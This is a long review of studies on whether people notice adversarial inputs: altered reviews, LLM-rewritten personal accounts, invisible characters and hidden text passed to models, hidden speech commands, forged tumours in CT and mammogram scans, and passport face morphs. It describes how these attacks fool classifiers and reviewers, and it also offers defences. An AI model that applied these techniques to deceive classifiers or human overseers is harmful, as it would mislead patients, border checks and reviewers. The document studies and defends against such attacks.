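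Some attacks probably changed the meaning of the text, and some probably left readers guessing. Readers gave the BAE and CLARE texts the original label only slightly more than half the time, yet rated them a little clearer than the average attacked text. They also gave them the lowest scores for preserving the meaning. Many of these texts were therefore readable but expressed a different opinion. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" fit equally well into "the food was ___". PWWS and PSO produced the least clear texts, so readers may have guessed more often on those.

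### What gives an altered text away

A text's clarity predicted readers' suspicion much better than the type of attack did. Readers thought 86.8% of the least clear attacked texts had been altered, but only 25.5% of the clearest, hardly more than the 21.4% for untouched texts. Readers can therefore barely detect an attack that leaves a review easy to read, at least in a text this short.

Readers became more suspicious and found the texts less clear as the share of changed words grew. This makes the comparison between attacks somewhat unfair, because FGA and IGA changed at most 20% of the words while the others could change up to 40%. FGA's low rate of suspicion may be partly due to that limit. The share of changed words had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

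When readers knew how many words had been changed, they found 52.4% of them, but some of that was luck. The attacks had changed nearly a quarter of the words on average in this part of the study, so picking the same number of words at random would have found nearly a quarter of the changed ones. When readers didn't know the number, they found 45.3% of the changed words, counting only texts they had already called altered.

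Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of attacked texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those in which they saw none (73.0%), and that readers saw fewer errors as more words changed, although an automatic grammar checker found more. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that there were no errors, and the simplest explanation for these odd results is that the answers were reversed in the analysis. The scores for the nine attacks also suggest this. CLARE has the most errors when readers saw only the attacked texts, but the fewest added errors when they also saw the originals. BERTAttack has the fewest in the first case and the most in the second. If the answers were reversed, readers were more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors, as one would expect.

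Language skill made little difference. Native speakers gave attacked texts the original label 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people with limited working English. People with professional but not native English were the most likely to call attacked texts altered, at 64.6%, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for the limited group. Without each group's false alarm rate, we can't tell whether the professional group was better at spotting attacks or just quicker to suspect any text.

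### Making the attacks harder to notice

Morris and colleagues had earlier run a similar test, in which ten people correctly classified 69.2% of a mixture of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers would have scored 69.4% on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered texts.

The researchers then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required the whole sentence to stay close to the original by a similar measure, and rejected any swap that a grammar checker flagged. Judges now classified only 58.8% correctly. Assuming they had no bias toward either answer, their d′ fell from about 1.0 to 0.44. But the attack's success rate on these reviews also fell, from 86.6% to 10.6%. As with the altered photographs in SCOOTER, the changes that fooled the classifier more often were also easier for people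 to notice.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem when they collected attacked texts for *Adversarial GLUE*, a test of language models. They discarded about 90% of what the attacks produced. Automatic filters first removed 60% to 80% of the texts, because they failed to fool other models or because too many words had changed. Five people then judged each remaining text, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed on its original label. Roughly half to two thirds of these texts failed, more often because the judges disagreed with each other than because they agreed on a new label. The paper therefore overstates what people contributed when it describes the discarded 90% as having either changed in meaning or misled people too.

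TextBugger, an attack that makes typing errors such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", produced the texts that held up best overall. Readers can see the error but can also tell which word the writer meant. They are therefore well placed to correct the machine's label, whereas a synonym that reads smoothly may mislead them.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared adversarial word replacements chosen by people with those chosen by programs under similar constraints. In most comparisons, independent judges' ratings of naturalness did not differ significantly between the two.

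### Long documents

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested readers on whole scientific papers, which are harder to read closely than a 50-word review. The papers were altered so that a language model acting as a reviewer would give them higher scores. In one collection, the attacks raised the model's total score by at least one point for 70% to 95% of papers, depending on the attack and the model.

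Thirty-one graduate students took part in the human test. They first saw an altered paper and a clean one and chose which was altered, or said they couldn't tell. They then saw a single altered paper, were told what kind of attack to look for, and tried to find the affected paragraph.

| Attack | Change | Couldn't tell which paper | Correct, among those who chose | Found the paragraph, among those who chose |
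|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 55% | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Stray punctuation | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Similar words | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Words that fit the context | 72% | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | Sentences in another style | 24% | 73% | 21% |

(The accuracy figures must leave out people who couldn't tell, because some rows would otherwise add up to more than 100%.)

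Of all participants, including those unwilling to choose, only about 14% correctly picked the paper altered by BERT-Attack, and 52% picked the one with stray punctuation. These figures are rough. The percentages fit about 29 answers per attack, which would mean that the 50% for BERT-Attack among those who chose is based on only eight people.

People had trouble noticing misspellings when they compared two long papers, but nearly everyone who gave an answer found them when told to look for misspellings in one paper. Readers could evidently see the errors but needed a reason to read every word. Telling readers to look didn't help much with BERT-Attack, which in one example changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". Both phrases look normal in a technical paper, so only someone who understood the method or checked the phrase against the rest of the paper would notice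 that the claim had changed.

StyleAdv rewrote sentences in a biblical style, which made the paper as a whole stand out. Lin and colleagues suggest that a style closer to academic writing, such as a non-native speaker's, would be harder to spot.

### Text rewritten by a language model

Language models can now rewrite a whole passage instead of swapping words one at a time. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewrites with people's. People and Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, rewrote written accounts of personal experiences to make a classifier switch its label between true and invented. They had up to ten attempts per account, had to keep its meaning, and saw the classifier's response after every attempt.

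The model got 90.6% of the invented accounts past the classifier, while people managed 52.7%. People did better with the true accounts, making 52.2% of them look invented. The model managed only 4.2%, because its rewrites made nearly everything look truthful.

Another 349 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how realistically each account followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. The model's rewrites averaged 3.66 and the untouched accounts 3.56, not a significant difference. People's rewrites averaged 3.15. The language model therefore seems to have avoided damaging the meaning, which is the main weakness of word swaps. The raters did not say whether they thought anyone had altered the texts, so the study doesn't show how often readers would notice.

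A reader who suspected that a language model had been used would have learned little, since many people use one to tidy up their writing. An honest user could submit much the same text as an attacker. A plain request to paraphrase, with no mention of lies or classifiers, changed the classifier's label to "truthful" for 35.4% of the invented accounts in a single attempt, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when the request was to fool the classifier.

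The reader also could not easily correct the label. Readers can find the writer's opinion in a film review, but a description of an event doesn't show whether it really happened. Pfründer and colleagues note that people who rely on intuition detect lies barely better than chance.

### Text that the reader never sees

Some attacks change the numerical codes that a computer uses to store text without visibly changing the text on screen. Some codes have no visible shape. A zero-width space in the middle of "refund", for example, leaves the word looking normal, but a classifier may receive two unfamiliar fragments instead of the whole word. Other codes produce nearly identical shapes, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Others control the direction of writing, so that the order on screen differs from the order in the file.

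An author can also hide whole sentences from human readers by setting them in white on a white background, shrinking them until they are illegible, or putting them in a part of a web page that the browser doesn't display. Software that extracts the text will usually pass the hidden sentences to the model too.

If $D(x)$ is what the screen shows for a file $x$, these attacks satisfy

$$D(x^*) = D(x), \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

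The reader sees only $D(x)$, so her answer can't depend on which file she was given. Her hit rate must therefore equal her false alarm rate, so d′ is zero however carefully she reads. She will still understand the message correctly, so she can overrule a wrong label if someone shows it to her.

The remedy is to ensure that the person and the model read the same text. Software can remove or highlight invisible characters before classification, although some have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and combined emoji. It can also convert the page to an image and extract the text from that, so the model receives roughly what a person would see. This may work less reliably for lookalike letters than for invisible characters, because the software has to infer which alphabet each letter belongs to.

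### Speech that sounds like noise

Sound is more like images than like text, because an attacker can change a recording by any amount. But one well-known attack makes changes that are easy to hear. It removes the features of an ordinary spoken command that people rely on but a speech recogniser does not. The recogniser still transcribes the command, while people hear a garbled noise. When the inventors asked listeners to transcribe the messages, nobody could, and the inventors concluded that people did not even recognise the clips as speech.

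Lepori and Firestone suspected that transcription was too demanding a test. Someone might notice the rhythm of speech or catch a word or two without being able to write down a whole sentence. They made new clips with the same method and ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online. About three quarters of the participants passed the checks on attention and sound quality. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every experiment.

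| Experiment | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hear a clip played forwards and backwards, and choose the one with speech | 70.6% |
| 2 | Hear one clip and say whether it contains speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | The same, with the two options shown only after the clip | 67.8% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a simple sum | 64.6% |

The backwards clips are a good control because they have the same length, loudness and pitch as the forwards ones. Experiment 2 seems harder than Experiment 1 mostly because the two experiments are designed differently. Listeners called 63.0% of the forwards clips and 38.5% of the backwards ones speech, which gives a d′ of 0.62. The paired test gives a d′ of 0.77 by the formula for two choices, and a repeat of the experiment, in which people scored 63.8%, gives 0.50.

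Experiments 3 to 5 tested whether people understood any of the words. In Experiment 3, a listener might hear "It is no use crying over spilled" and choose between "milk" and "medicine". Seeing the options could have helped people hear the phrase, since distorted speech is easier to make out when you know what to expect. Experiment 4 therefore showed the options only after the clip had finished, and people who played it just once still got 69.8% right. But Lepori and Firestone had chosen the 20 phrases that listeners in Experiment 2 found easiest to classify, so scores for typical clips would probably be lower.

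Answering the sums, such as "six minus two", was meant to require hearing every word. People who caught only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller answer, so Lepori and Firestone checked the trials where that strategy would fail, and found that 67.8% of answers were correct. This check addresses listeners who heard only the operation, but not those who heard only the numbers. Someone who heard "six" and "two" would know that the answer was 8 or 4, and usually only one of those would be among the choices.

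If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 64.6% would mean that they knew about 29% of the answers. This is far more than they seemed to understand in the transcription test, but they would still have failed to understand most of the messages.

Someone whose phone is under attack may need to catch only a little of the hidden message. Lepori and Firestone point out that a person who hears mostly nonsense but catches "9-1-1" might realise what the phone is about to do. A burst of strange noise might also alarm her even if she didn't recognise it as speech, and the comparison with equally strange backwards clips doesn't measure this. On the other hand, the participants didn't face the distractions of daily life, knew that a "robot" had hidden messages in the clips, and could replay them.

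### Sound that people can barely hear

Other attacks hide a command inside a recording of normal speech or music, which makes them more like perturbed photographs. Lepori and Firestone did not test these commands but expect them to be particularly hard to decipher. The inventors of one such attack, whom they cite, acknowledge that people can hear the change if they "listen closely" and can tell the altered recording from the clean one. A listener at home has no clean recording for comparison and may mistake a faint hiss for a poor connection.

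Like invisible characters, ultrasonic attacks are impossible for people to notice, however closely they pay attention, because they use frequencies above the range of human hearing. The defence is similar too. The attack's inventors suggest using microphones that suppress the frequencies people can't hear.

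## Do trained specialists spot manipulated images?

Most of the experiments so far tested people with no special knowledge of the pictures. A radiologist has read thousands of scans and knows what an untouched one looks like, so she might notice changes that a volunteer would miss. But she also relies on particular features, such as a dense spot in a lung, and an attacker who knows what they are can forge them.

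### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained a classifier to separate mammograms with cancer from those without. They then trained two image generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and one to remove it from mammograms showing cancer. The classifier had labelled 363 test images correctly, and the edits changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and inserting it did so on 209 of 319.

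When the classifier labels a mammogram with a forged tumour as cancer, the label may be correct for the image and wrong only for the patient. The classifier sorted the forged images by their new content better than it had sorted the real ones. A random image with cancer scored higher than a random image without it 94% of the time for the forgeries and 82% of the time for the real mammograms, presumably because the forgeries were more clear-cut than most real patients' images.

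Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real. They could answer "unsure" and did not have to make a diagnosis. They saw the images one at a time, at about half the original width and height, and could not go back. They started with 100 images that they knew were real, then judged another 100 without being told that these were all real too. They then judged 436 images, half of them forged.

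For the instruction, each radiologist studied 100 real images beside their forged versions and a picture of the difference between the two, with no further explanation, and then judged 440 new images, again half forged. In the table, false alarms are real images that a radiologist did not call real, including a few marked "unsure".

| Years in breast imaging | Forgeries caught, before instruction | False alarms, before | Forgeries caught, after | False alarms, after |
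|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | under 1% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Before instruction, the radiologists tested by Zhou and colleagues caught between 29% and 71% of the manipulated images, but they differed widely in how readily they called an image manipulated. The radiologist who caught 51% also judged a third of the real images to be manipulated, so her sensitivity (d′) was 0.4. The one who caught 71% had a d′ of 2.1 and spent about 7 seconds on each image. The least experienced radiologist spent about 19 seconds and did little better than guessing.

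Zhou and colleagues think that instruction helped the more experienced readers. The reader with 12 years' experience did improve, catching many more forgeries and raising only a few more false alarms. The reader with 13 years' experience mostly became more likely to call any image fake, whether or not it was. Across all five readers, the average hit rate rose from 46% to 49% and the false alarm rate from 17% to 22%, so overall accuracy stayed at about 64%.

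The radiologists may have learned something from seeing forgeries, even without instruction. When all 100 images were real, three of the five radiologists failed to recognise 40% or more of them as real. The radiologist with seven years' experience later doubted only 6% of the real images when forgeries were mixed in.

Two of the radiologists also judged smaller images, with forgeries made separately at that size. Their d′ was roughly twice as high on these as on the larger images (1.8 versus 1.0 for one radiologist, 0.9 versus 0.4 for the other). Zhou and colleagues found that the larger forgeries were more convincing, even though larger images give a specialist more detail to examine.

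### CT scans before and after a warning

The mammogram study doesn't show whether the forged cancers would have misled the breast radiologists, because they made no diagnoses. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether forgeries mislead radiologists' diagnoses of lung scans. Their software cuts a small cube out of a three-dimensional CT scan and blanks out the middle, which one of two networks then fills to match the surrounding tissue. One network learned from cubes with larger nodules, the lumps that may be cancer, and the other from cubes with only tiny harmless ones. The software then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back.

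Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. Software had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with added tumours and gave a clean result in 94% of the cases with removed ones. They made almost no mistakes on the 20 untouched scans. They said that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The more experienced radiologists judged the added tumours to be more dangerous, though with three people this may be chance.

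When asked afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a tumour.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours and missed 87% of the removals. The paper's results section gives 70% and 90%, apparently because its averages include the results of an AI screening model that the attack also fooled. Three radiologists judged five scans with added tumours each, so the 60% is only nine judgements out of 15, but the drop from 99% is too large to be luck.

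The warning helped much less with removals. The radiologists identified two of the 30 removals they assessed and wrongly suspected a removal at five of 23 untouched places. A radiologist can examine a fake tumour directly, but finding a removal means searching both lungs for a patch of healthy tissue that looks slightly wrong. Mirsky and colleagues add that the radiologists had little confidence in their answers, so in practice they might not report a suspicion.

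Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. In a further test, one of the three radiologists judged ten scans with real tumours and ten into which a program had pasted a tumour copied from another patient. The radiologist caught all ten pasted tumours, because they cut across airways or had the wrong kind of noise, but also called three of the real ones fake. The same radiologist had noticed a telltale pattern in some of the better forgeries, so the other two might have done worse.

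### Why forged content is harder to catch than noise

Like Schneider and Apruzzese, Zhou and colleagues argue that specialists can notice an attack even when the added noise is invisible, because the classifier may report cancer in a breast that looks healthy to them. An attacker who replaces the whole scan also risks detection, because the new scan may not match the patient's anatomy, earlier scans or medical history.

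If an attacker edits only the tumour, the rest of the scan still belongs to the patient, and the classifier's output agrees with what the radiologist sees. She may take this agreement as confirmation, although her reading and the classifier's output are based on the same forged scan. Even if she interprets the scan correctly, she will reach the wrong diagnosis unless she notices the forgery.

This is a good argument, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it by showing radiologists scans with added noise. It also assumes that the radiologist reads the scan herself and trusts her own reading, but wrong advice from an AI system can mislead radiologists. Earlier scans could still expose some edits, such as the removal of a tumour that was never treated. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners attach a digital signature to every scan, which would let software detect even realistic changes.

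### Scans of patients who do not exist

Several recent studies tested whether specialists can detect scans generated entirely by a program. They do not test resistance to attacks on classifiers, because nobody designed the scans to make a classifier err. For example, a classifier that reports a broken wrist in a synthetic X-ray of a broken wrist has read the picture correctly.

In the best-known study, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) gave 17 radiologists 154 X-rays, half of them made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The radiologists first rated the images' quality and made diagnoses without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual, seven said that some images were AI-generated. The widely reported figure of 41% is this share of radiologists, not of images. Blum (2026) adds in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76%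 of the participants had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

Once radiologists knew that some of the X-rays were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (RSNA, 2026), a statement from the society that published the study. The average was 70% on chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised generator. The fakes often looked too perfect. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists the most common clues as overly smooth bones, uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue.

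Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams tested 182 radiologists on 20 synthetic and 10 real medical images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that the radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, a d′ of about 1.6. They did best on X-rays (91%) and worst on CT scans (70%), though 30 images are too few to compare types of scan reliably. Only 24% recognised the most convincing fake, a CT scan of a head, as synthetic.

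Fake X-rays are no longer easy to spot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used newer image generators from OpenAI and Google to create chest X-rays showing disease, either from a written description alone or by editing a healthy person's X-ray. Four radiologists flagged as fake 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text alone, 34.0% of the edited ones and 7.6% of the real ones. Their d′ was therefore about 1.6 for the text-only X-rays and 1.0 for the edited ones.

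This supports the view that specialists find edited scans harder to spot than invented ones. The edited X-rays keep a real person's anatomy and the texture of a real image, so the generator has fewer chances to introduce errors. In the test, 80% of the images were synthetic, a far higher share than in any hospital, which may have affected how readily the radiologists suspected a fake.

Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the edited X-rays they had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the edited one 79% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84% for Google's, compared with 50% for guessing. The flaws were visible, but the radiologists needed a real X-ray for comparison and had to know that one of the two was edited.

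Results for other kinds of medical image also depend on the generator. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025), gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the fakes from an older kind of generator but mistook more than three quarters of those from a diffusion model for real or lightly processed images. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists flagged 19.3% of the synthetic brain scans and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic, which is no better than guessing.

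### Passport photographs that match two people

A face morph blends photographs of two people into one that resembles both. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain how it can defeat border checks. One person applies for a passport with the morph and receives a genuine document. Both people can then travel on it, because the photograph looks enough like each of them to pass face-recognition software and a border guard. The morph works best if the two people are of the same sex and similar in age and race. To someone who knows neither of them, it looks like a photograph of a stranger.

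Unlike the noise in the panda photograph, a morph fools people and software alike because it really does look like both travellers. The officer can catch it only by noticing that the photograph is a blend. Blending can leave traces, such as a double outline around the iris, but an attacker can retouch them or print and rescan the photograph.

Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested 469 people, mostly government employees whose job is checking identities, and 103 students. One test showed a suspect photograph beside a trusted one, such as one taken at a border gate. The other, which only the officials took, showed the suspect photograph alone.

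| Group | Accuracy with a trusted photograph | Accuracy with one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Students | 56.9% | – |

The scores are hard to interpret because they may not follow the study's own definition of accuracy. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photographs, so guessing would average 50%. But the lowest individual score with one photograph was 33.3%, exactly the share of correct answers someone would get by calling all 180 photographs genuine, since 120 were morphs. If the scores are shares of correct answers, calling every photograph a morph would have scored 66.7%, higher than any group's average in the table.

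When the officials compared digital images with a trusted photograph, they missed 39% of the morphs and rejected 37% of the genuine photographs, a d′ of about 0.6, where 0 is chance. Godage and colleagues conclude that algorithms detect morphs better than people do. The best algorithm they tested with a trusted photograph caught every morph and rejected 4% of genuine photographs, but another classified every image as a morph.

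Algorithms can also score better in one test than they would elsewhere. According to Ngan and Grother, software that examines a single photograph works well on morphs made by the same programs as those it trained on, but often very poorly on other kinds. Software that also uses a trusted photograph is more consistent. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026) reports that a leading algorithm of this type would catch about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%.

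Suppose 10 of 10,000 travellers carry a morphed photograph. That algorithm would catch about seven of them and stop 100 honest travellers. At the rates in Godage and colleagues' test, the officials would catch six and stop about 3,650 honest travellers. Real officers would not stop a third of all travellers, so they would have to be much less suspicious and would miss more morphs.

### What experience adds

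Years of practice made little difference in most of these studies. Tordjman and colleagues found no correlation between experience and accuracy, and neither did Cronshaw and Williams. In Godage and colleagues' study, officials with no training in face comparison averaged 62.8% with a trusted photograph, and those with more than five years of training averaged 62.5%.

Expertise helps somewhat more when the images match the specialist's field. Radiologists who specialise in bones and muscles did significantly better than others on Tordjman and colleagues' X-rays. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that radiologists in Cronshaw and Williams's study had a small advantage on images from their own specialty, scoring 80.7% compared with 76.9% on others.

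Face comparison experts had the highest average score at spotting morphs, but their individual scores ranged from 24% to 99.5% when they had a trusted photograph for comparison. Their skill is much clearer in the task they train for, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, forensic examiners scored 90% on a difficult test of this kind, compared with 82% for students. Morphs undermine that skill because they really do resemble the person the examiner is comparing them with.

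Radiologists train for years to find disease in genuine scans. They seldom learn that a scan was fake, so their ordinary work probably gives them little chance to get better at spotting forgeries.

### Warnings, tips and practice

People who don't know about morphs, which are blends of two faces, are easily fooled by them. Godage and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 28 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, without knowing that some were morphs. They accepted an even blend as a match 68% of the time. A vague warning may not be enough. When participants in *Detecting morphed passport photos* (2018) had to look for images that "don't look quite right", they found morphs no more often than they would have by guessing.

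In a training exercise, participants choosing between a morph and a genuine photograph still made errors about 10% of the time, even though the morphs were unretouched. *Face morphing attacks* (2019) used better morphs and found that tips and training brought little or no improvement. This makes sense if training mainly teaches people to look for particular flaws, such as a faint second hairline, because an attacker who knows those flaws can remove them.

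Practice may improve accuracy more. In Godage and colleagues' test of 400 pairs of photographs, the officials' average accuracy rose from 57.5% in the first hundred pairs to 69.5% in the last hundred. They saw only their overall score during the test, with no direct feedback on individual pairs. Part of the gain may have come from answering "morphed" more often, because the paper's breakdown lists only 16 pairs with two genuine photographs. Godage and colleagues found no clear improvement with single photographs.

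## Does human review stop adversarial inputs in working systems?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put an altered image, text or sound in front of someone and asked about it. In a working system, a reviewer can stop an attack only if the input reaches her, she examines the input as well as the machine's answer, and she overrules that answer. Her chance of stopping it is the product of three probabilities, each assuming that the previous step has happened:

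$$P(\text{stops}) = P(\text{reaches her}) \times P(\text{examines}) \times P(\text{overrules})$$

If each step succeeds 80% of the time, she stops about half of the attacks.

### Which inputs reach a person

Having people check everything is expensive, so organisations often send them only the cases the classifier is unsure about. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe how a security company they call Sigma does this with phishing sites, which are fake web pages that collect passwords or card details. Sigma's detector compares the look of each page with stored pages from well-known brands. It blocks pages that closely resemble a brand's page but aren't genuine, treats pages that resemble none of them as harmless, and queues those in between for security staff.

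An attacker can avoid human review by making the classifier confidently wrong. In 2017, Yahoo released an image filter that gives each picture a score from 0 to 1. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) says that a score below 0.2 means the picture is probably safe and a score above 0.8 means it is explicit. Suppose a website publishes everything below 0.2, deletes everything above 0.8 and sends the rest to moderators. If an explicit picture scores 0.9, the classifier puts the odds that it is explicit at 9 to 1. Each point that an attacker takes off the classifier's logit (its score before the softmax) divides those odds by about 2.7.

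| Reduction in the logit | New score | What happens to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | The website deletes it |
| 2 | 0.55 | Moderators see it |
| 4 | 0.14 | The website publishes it |
| 12 | 0.00006 | The website publishes it |

Moderators see this picture only if the attack lowers the logit by 0.8 to 3.6 points. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, changing each pixel value by 0.008 moved the score by 12. A drop that large would take the picture past the review range, so moderators would see only weaker attacks.

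*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) likewise warns that a successful perturbation can leave a model confident in its answer. Its detector instead measures how well an image matches many general descriptions, and how much those matches change when the image is slightly altered. The detector works well on the kinds of attack it was trained on and keeps much of its accuracy on others. A system could use a detector like this to decide which images people see, although attackers can also design inputs to evade it.

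Random checks of a classifier's confident decisions can reveal how often it makes common mistakes, but they will stop very few rare attacks. If an attacker has altered 100 of a million items and reviewers check a random 1%, they will see 10,000 items, of which one on average is an attack.

Review can also come too late. Sigma blocks a page immediately only when its detector is confident, so users could already see the pages in its review queue. The staff's verdicts mainly help improve the detector, so they protect later users more than the first ones.

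### When almost everything is genuine

Suppose instead that reviewers see all million items and say whether each one looks altered. They flag 40% of the 100 attacks and 10% of the 999,900 untouched items. This is a d′ of 1.03, about the same as for the readers who judged reviews with swapped words. The share of flagged items that are attacks is

$$\frac{40}{40 + 99{,}990} \approx 0.04\%$$

or one in 2,500. Somebody would have to investigate about 100,000 items to find the 40 attacks, and the other 60 would still get through.

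Reviewers could avoid most of the false alarms by flagging only items they are nearly sure about. With the same d′ and a false alarm rate of 0.03%, they would flag 300 untouched items, but they would also catch less than 1% of the attacks, so probably one of the 100 or none.

People at work do seem to be about this cautious. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studies five companies that receive over 60 million emails a month. Automatic filters stop 17% of these emails, and employees report about 14,000 of the rest, or 0.03%, as suspicious. Security experts examine the reported emails and find that 61.3% are spam, 35.0% legitimate and 3.7% malicious.

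Employees reported about 500 malicious emails a month that had passed every automatic filter. One in 27 reported emails was malicious, a far better ratio than one in 2,500. The companies encourage reporting and often send simulated phishing emails for practice. The figures don't give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many malicious emails employees received and did not report. Many of these emails were probably also easier to spot than a well-made perturbation.

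### Asking what the input shows

A reviewer can correct the machine's error even if she doesn't notice the alteration. She can label each item herself, without seeing the machine's label, and the system can raise an alarm whenever the two labels differ.

Suppose the machine mislabels all 100 attacked items and 2% of the others. Suppose also that the reviewer mislabels 1% of all items, the alterations don't change what she sees, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

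| | "Is this altered?" | "What does this show?" |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that raise an alarm | 40 | about 99 |
| Other alarms | about 100,000 | about 29,600 |
| Ordinary machine errors among the other alarms | not known | about 19,800 |

There are still about 300 alarms for every attack, but two thirds of them now come from ordinary errors that the organisation would want to correct anyway. The organisation also doesn't need to work out which disagreements are attacks, as long as it ends up with the right label.

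This approach would work well for the panda labelled "gibbon". It fails if the attack changes what the reviewer sees, as with a forged tumour or a face morph, or if people can't judge the label themselves, as when telling true stories from invented ones.

A person who reviews every item has to do all the work the machine was supposed to save. At six seconds per item, roughly what most of SCOOTER's participants needed, a million items would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The machine then serves as a second opinion. This may be worthwhile for medical scans, which specialists already read one by one, but hardly for every picture on a social network.

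### Do specialists overrule wrong advice?

Many reviewers see the machine's answer before they decide, which can make them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. This tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own better judgement is called automation bias, and several studies have measured it in radiologists. The studies did not use adversarial images, but they show how often specialists reject a wrong answer they are able to correct.

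Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
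|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the advice was wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. All the readings came with advice, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

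*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, cautions that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The system also had a high error rate, at 30% of the main set. Radiologists might trust a more accurate system even more, and would then be less prepared for a rare attack.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists worked without AI the first time, with AI advice the second time, and with advice and heatmaps (a kind of saliency map) the third. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

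The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when it appeared before they had made a decision. When it appeared afterwards, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 33.9% of cases. Deciding first therefore gave them little protection when they could still revise their decision. A system that treats disagreement as a warning should keep the reviewer's first answer, even if she later changes it.

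Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the readings with heatmaps always came last, so part of the drop may have come from the radiologists learning to be more careful with the system. Heatmaps might also help less in a real attack. The researchers changed only the recommendation, so a heatmap from the unaltered AI could have contradicted it. An attack on the image would affect the AI itself, and the heatmap might support the wrong answer.

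Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, which could help with ordinary errors. But if an attack made the system confident in a wrong answer, a reviewer who saw that confidence would have even less reason to object.

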